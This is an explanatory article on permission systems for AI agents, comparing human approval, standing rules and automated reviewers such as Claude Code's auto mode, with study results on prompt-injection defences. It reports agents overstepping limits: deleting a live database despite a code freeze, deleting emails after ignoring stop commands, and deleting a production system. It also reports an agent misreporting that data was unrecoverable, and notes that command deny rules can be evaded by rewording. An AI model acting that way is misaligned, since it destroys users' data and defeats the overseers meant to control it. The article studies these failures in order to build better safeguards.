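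In the original design, according to Anthropic's engineering account, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. This keeps the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve something. The reviewer also does not receive the files and web pages the agent has read, since an attacker may have planted instructions there. Without them, however, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it wants to cancel or made the name up.

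The review has two stages. A quick check errs towards blocking, and the model then reasons more carefully about only the actions that this check flags. Of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also let through more of the dangerous actions. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases of overreach, meaning actions that went beyond what the user's task authorised, the quick check alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%.

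In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), which does not clearly authorise overwriting the code's shared history. The user's consent has what Hart called open texture, because its wording leaves some cases unclear. Anthropic says it has found no change to the reviewer's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

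If Anthropic's server should review an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action, so this layer fails closed.

Users can also type a limit into the conversation, such as "don't push". The reviewer treats this as a reason to block matching actions, but it has to find the instruction in the conversation each time. The instruction can disappear when the conversation gets too long for the model and the software shortens the earlier part (compaction). Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

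A deny rule for a command matches the command's text, so an agent can often run the same program by wording the command differently. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends adding a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, however it is worded.

### What users allow

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement also shows how people used these controls before automated review became the default. In the second row, a plan is a description of intended changes that the agent presents before making them.

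| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for commands | 49.5% |
| Users whose rule allowed any command | 5% |
| Users with a rule that was nearly as broad | 43% |
| Interactive sessions that started with permission checks off | 25% |

Anthropic takes the contrast between the first two rows as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual commands. That is plausible, since a plan describes the whole approach in words, while a command may be hard to interpret on its own. But people may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and a plan gives them more to disagree with. The 39% figure shows that users are willing to say no, but not that they would notice a dangerous step.

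The 5% and 43% appear to be shares of all active command-line users. If so, nearly everyone who had written an allow rule had written one that permits almost anything. A typical broad rule allows every command that starts with `python`. The user probably only wanted the agent to run a few scripts without asking, but Python runs whatever program it receives, so the rule also allows a program that deletes the user's files or sends them to a stranger.

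Auto mode suspends these broad rules until the user leaves the mode, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review. It overrides the user's own rules on the assumption that the user did not mean to allow everything those rules permit. The evidence on over-permission in cloud systems supports that assumption, although some users may have understood what they were allowing.

Some of the sessions without checks may also have been reasonable. Anthropic advises turning checks off only in an isolated environment, such as a disposable virtual machine, where the agent can't damage anything important. The 25% figure doesn't separate sessions in such environments from sessions on computers that hold company data.

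### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared sessions under case-by-case approval with sessions under automated review. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent's actions did and how explicitly the user had asked for them. A harm score of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database.

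Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

This does not show that automated review caused the difference, because users were not randomly assigned to a review method. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work where a mistake could do serious damage. Users who choose automated review may also differ in experience or in how clearly they write their requests.

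The use of flagged sessions adds another problem. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions with each method, and 63 in each group contain serious harm. The safety system flags all the harmful sessions, but also flags more harmless ones under automated review. (These counts are invented to match Anthropic's percentages.)

| Method | All sessions | Flagged sessions | Sessions with serious harm | Share of flagged | Share of all |
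|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 10,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% | 0.63% |
| Automated review | 10,000 | 2,625 | 63 | 2.4% | 0.63% |

The methods are equally safe in this example, yet the flagged sessions give the same result that Anthropic reported. If the safety system instead flagged fewer harmless sessions under automated review, the real advantage would be larger than it looks. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of flagged or unflagged sessions, so readers can't tell which happened. The grades also came from a model, which could have misjudged what a user wanted in the same way as auto mode's reviewer. The comparison is still evidence that serious harm occurred in real work under manual approval, but controlled experiments can test the difference between the methods more directly.

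### Limits that existed only in words

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far. Public accounts of three earlier incidents involving other companies' agents give enough detail to examine whether software enforced the relevant limit.

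In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a service that builds software from users' descriptions, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for business software companies. The database held 1,206 executive records and about as many company profiles. SaaStr had told the agent to observe a code freeze, when nobody may change the software, and had repeated this in eleven warnings in capitals.

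None of those warnings changed what the agent could do. SaaStr says that Replit offered no way to enforce a code freeze. The app also used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr had not realised, and the agent could change it directly. Afterwards the agent wrongly said that the data could not be recovered. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered it, but an override that relied on the agent's advice would have failed.

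Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, saying that such a deletion "should never be possible". Replit separated the test and live databases, and its documentation now says that the agent cannot modify the live one. The agent can still change the live database indirectly, because publishing the app applies any changes the agent has made to the test database's structure, such as removing a column. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only if the user approves.

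Replit also added a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it would enforce a code freeze.

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and not to act until she said so. This worked for weeks on a test inbox, but when she connected her main inbox, the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

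Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*. The test inbox, which held little of value, was also smaller, so it may never have produced a conversation long enough to need compaction. If so, her test missed the failure because the faulty step never ran, which is much the same reason that Google's gradual release missed its blank-field bug.

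Yue's commands to stop were also only text, and the agent ignored them. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. Read-only access to the mailbox would have been enough for the task she had set, and compaction would not have removed that restriction. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her* reports that she called the episode a "rookie mistake". Plenty of less expert users could make the same mistake, because when an agent has followed an instruction for weeks, they can't tell from its behavior whether it has the power to disobey.

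### A role that allowed too much at Amazon

In the third case, the enforced limit was too loose. In December 2025 an interruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes without oversight, and that the agent caused a 13-hour outage by choosing to delete and rebuild the system. The agent reportedly had an operator's permissions, and Amazon did not require a colleague to review such changes.

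Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It blames user error and a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It adds that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted Amazon about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had used "a role with broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorisation before every action unless users configure it differently.

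The two accounts are compatible on the main point. The permission system enforced the role, much as it had at Capital One, but the role allowed the damaging change. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have stopped a person as well as an agent. The agent's choice is still relevant, because an engineer with the same role might have made a small repair instead of deleting the system. People can hold an excess permission for years without having a reason to use it, and an agent that picks its own way to reach a goal may be the first to try it.

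In their statements, neither Amazon nor the spokesperson said whether Kiro requested approval that day or, if it did, what the engineer saw. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, but this safeguard still depends on the reviewer understanding the request.

Automated review can sometimes catch an excessive role when someone grants it. In an internal case Anthropic describes, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The automated reviewer compared the role with the request and blocked the grant. At Amazon, the engineer already had the broad role, so a reviewer monitoring the agent would have had to block the deletion itself.

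## Experiments comparing advance rules, human approval and automated review

Users chose their own review method in the flagged sessions that Anthropic compared, but an experimenter can assign one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared standing rules, case-by-case approval and automated review among 113 people in the US who did not work in software.

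### One simulated day under three permission systems

Each participant supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, errands and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Everything was simulated, so nobody's money or data was at risk. The study took about 11 minutes on average, including the questionnaires.

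The three groups saw the same actions in the same plain language, but made decisions differently.

- With case-by-case approval, participants allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a model had judged the actions before the study. It allowed eight and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- With standing rules, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

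| | Case-by-case approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The 53.9% figure shows how people decide after a model has removed most of the harmless prompts. It does not measure how well the model blocks overreach, because the model left all seven decisions about overreach to people.

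After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimated that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Yan also applied a stricter test, because making several comparisons increases the likelihood of finding a difference by chance. The difference from case-by-case approval remained statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the difference from automated review was just above the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.068).

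Also, not all participants were randomly assigned. Random assignment had produced only 16 usable participants with standing rules, so Yan recruited 19 more for that group alone. These late recruits could have differed from the other participants, but they did not create the result, because the gaps were slightly larger, at 25 and 19 points, among the 94 randomly assigned participants.

### Why standing rules blocked less

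Participants mostly used their rules to postpone the decision. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". When an "ask" rule later prompted them, they usually approved the action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 by hand, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

| Rule that covered the overreach action | Actions | Blocked | Went ahead |
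|---|---|---|---|
| "Allow" or "never" | 46 | 31 (67%) | 15 |
| "Ask" | 199 | 66 (33%) | 133 |

Rules that applied without a prompt blocked overreach at twice the rate of rules that prompted the user. But participants chose their own rules, so forcing everyone to choose between "allow" and "never" might not block two-thirds of overreach. Someone who chose "never" for private information would probably have refused at a prompt too, and someone who chose "ask" might have chosen "allow" if "ask" had not been available.

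The 67% also depends heavily on the private information category, where both actions were overreach. Ten participants chose "never" for that category and two chose "allow", so their rules blocked 20 of 24 overreach actions and no required ones. The other three categories mixed required actions with overreach. There, the rules that settled whether an action was allowed blocked only 11 of 22 overreach actions, and the "never" rules also blocked 11 required actions. This fits Kaplow's analysis, in which a rule works best when the cases it covers are alike.

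Self-selection also affects how often participants approved actions when prompted. Participants with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% under case-by-case approval and 46% under automated review. For reading private messages, the rates were 74%, 35% and 43%. The ten people who had chosen "never" for private information were not asked about reading private messages, so a more permissive group answered that prompt.

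But this kind of selection cannot explain the whole difference. Even if participants had seen prompts for all 46 settled actions and refused every one, the group would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed by chance. Yan did not collect participants' reasons.

Participants also sometimes changed their minds. Before the simulated day, they had said how an assistant should handle examples much like the later actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later faced the matching overreach action under an ask rule, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it. Some may have had good reasons, since travel insurance can look more attractive on the day of a trip. An ask rule lets people change their minds for such reasons, but it doesn't enforce their earlier answers.

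### Dangerous commands in a coding session

For a more technical test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

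The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of them. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Those six were about 5% of the 116 that auto mode allowed. However, the testers saw every prompt. People who saw only the few commands that a model flagged as doubtful might examine them more carefully.

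Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because even at their early rate testers would have missed about five in six dangerous commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. The comparison also covered only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode clearly doesn't refuse everything, since it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier test. But the company was testing its own product. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that he was convinced auto mode beats constant human approval, but he pointed out that it still missed 11% of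 the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation that it resists planted instructions.

### Why people blocked 60% in one study and 14% in the other

The testers did no better than Yan's participants, even though the planted commands were clearly dangerous and most of the overreach in Yan's study was mild. One possible reason is that people can refuse mild overreach without spotting a problem. Someone who doesn't want a $25 lounge pass can say no without noticing that it goes beyond the task. But people allowed overreach that seemed helpful. Under case-by-case approval, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the group's blocking rate would have been 68%.

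The prompts also differed in what they showed. "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" describes the consequence, but users have to interpret a command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the prompt directly. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks permission to send the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the data came from.

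They assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
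| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Adding information cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%, although people took longer and refused a few more safe requests. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence had any benefit beyond that of supplying the full log. The adjusted difference was 7.9 points, but the data are also compatible with no improvement or a slight worsening. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

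Bad requests were also far more common in the two smaller studies.

| | Everyday assistant, case-by-case | Approval screens, short description | Coding session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 20 | 1,053 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 12 | Over 50 in some sessions |
| Bad requests per person | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Bad requests blocked | 60% | 45% | 14% |

People have more reason to read requests carefully when every few prompts include a questionable one than when they have just approved 40 harmless commands in a row. The coding study is more realistic in this respect, because dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work, but it may understate how carefully people protect their own files. Neither 60% nor 14% is therefore a good estimate of how much people catch in general. Higher stakes don't guarantee good decisions either. Bybit's signers approved a theft that their screen displayed as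 a routine transfer.

### What automated review misses

Auto mode did worse on real overreach than on the planted commands. Its 17% miss rate in Anthropic's earlier test is based on only 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about whether the user had consented, not about the danger. Consent is seldom in doubt when a clearly dangerous command is planted in a coding session, because nothing the user has said appears to authorise it.

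Vague requests make it harder to judge what a user has consented to. For *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 requests whose purpose was clear but which left the exact target, extent or risk open. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Code's auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized.

A fixed rule caused part of this, because auto mode doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. When the usual command for a task was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file. But among the 160 actions the model did review, it still missed 70.3% of the overreach and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and 17% to the different workload and do not see a contradiction. They tested the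 version available in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since.

Models can judge requests very accurately when permissions are written precisely. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 1,215 requests governed by formal access policies. The models decided 99.1%, 84.2% and 69.4% of them correctly. The best model wrongly approved only one request, letting a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it.

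Requiring the second-best model to approve each request as well corrected that one mistake but blocked 171 lawful requests. The second reviewer is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong approval does over 171 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Ordinary policy software answers all 1,215 requests correctly, since it supplied the reference answers. A company that already has a formal policy therefore gains nothing by asking a model to interpret it.

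Jing and colleagues also found that an action could be blocked without the reviewer judging it forbidden. In a second set of tests, a smaller model gave no usable decision on at least 117 of 160 requests when asked for a structured explanation. The system blocked the action each time this happened, so the reviewer would have looked excellent to someone who counted only the forbidden actions it stopped.

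A reviewer may also lack the facts, even when the user's wishes are clear. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove temporary files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which follows instructions stored in the project. A reviewer that reads only the command cannot tell whether those instructions delete temporary files or the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, which first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access. A model then reviews which files changed and decides whether to keep or undo the result.

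They tested Caper on 682 programming tasks in which a careless agent could cause harm.

| Approval method | Tasks that ended in harm | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% |
| Rule-based checker, with a model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% |

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so their result may not match what Anthropic's customers get. Auto mode also ran inside Claude Code, while the other systems in the table ran the agent in a different program. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper, 10% of tasks ended in harm, which is a fairer comparison with auto mode's 14.8%.

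In a second test, every dangerous task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Caper's own reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without information about the command's effects, but only 1% with it. A trial run of this kind suits changes to files better than emails or payments, which nobody can take back once sent.

### What fixed rules block and what work they lose

Recent tests of fixed rules mostly concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts the rules, a solver checks them against security requirements, and people review them, all before the agent starts work. The rules then stay fixed. For each action, a model fills in predefined fields, such as whether a detail came from an untrusted source,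 and the rules determine whether the action may run.

The experiments used AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent often has to act on information it finds along the way. The results below are for agents running on the model DeepSeek-v4-pro. The first column of figures covers tasks without an attack.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
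| ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| ActGov, with rules written for another benchmark | 10.0% | 0% |
| Progent, which restricts each tool and its inputs | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL, which keeps untrusted data out of the agent's planning | 0% | 0% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL here, but this is little evidence of security because CaMeL completed no tasks, which left an attacker little to exploit. ActGov let the agent do most of its useful work when the rules suited the tasks. Rules taken from AgentDojo, an older benchmark with more predictable tasks, blocked every attack but also nearly all the work. Using the newer benchmark's rules on AgentDojo cut task completion there from 75.5% to 22.4%. In both cases, the tasks included situations that the rule writers had not foreseen, and the rules refused by default.

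A rival system's results depend on how researchers set it up. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CaMeL completed 20% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with the same DeepSeek model, but its developers had reported 77% with their own configuration.

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules meant to work for any task. For each action, a model answers five multiple-choice questions, including whether the action is risky, whether the tool serves the user's goal, and whether the details match the request. A short list of fixed rules turns the answers into a decision. Suppose Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, but a note planted by Eve tells the agent to pay Eve instead. A rule that allows payments would permit both transfers. With MetaPermit, the model should answer that Eve's account doesn't match the request, and the rules then refuse the payment.

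With Qwen3-235B, this cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 26.5% to zero, while the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 62.4% to 50.1%. These are averages, and the results varied widely by type of task.

| Type of task | Completed without a defence | Completed with MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 65% | 77% |
| Shopping | 45% | 9% |
| Daily life | 61% | 15% |
| Work on GitHub | 69% | 19% |

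The last three types come from AgentDyn, where the agent may need to follow instructions it finds in a document or message. This makes it harder for MetaPermit to tell useful instructions from an attacker's. Office work improved because the undefended agent sometimes followed the attacker and neglected the user's task.

A fixed rule can also give inconsistent decisions if the facts it receives keep changing. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 requests to MetaPermit 20 times each. The model's five answers stayed the same every time for only three requests. For another 18, the answers changed but the fixed rules still gave the same decision. Decisions were therefore fully consistent for 42% of requests, compared with 32% when a model decided directly. The other 58% could be allowed on one attempt and refused on the next.

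*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes another hybrid, ConLeash, which turns each of the user's decisions into a narrow rule. For example, an agent searching for prices might prompt the user to allow searches of either one file or the whole sales folder. Later searches within the chosen limit run without a prompt, but a search elsewhere prompts the user again. In recordings of 50 real agent sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 actions that crossed such a limit.

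In a trial, 16 people granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when they could limit them this way as when a permission covered the whole tool. Yan's participants may therefore have chosen "ask" so often partly because their four categories were too broad. A narrower permission can still cover more than the user intends. For example, a user who allows searches of the sales folder also allows searches of whatever colleagues save there later.
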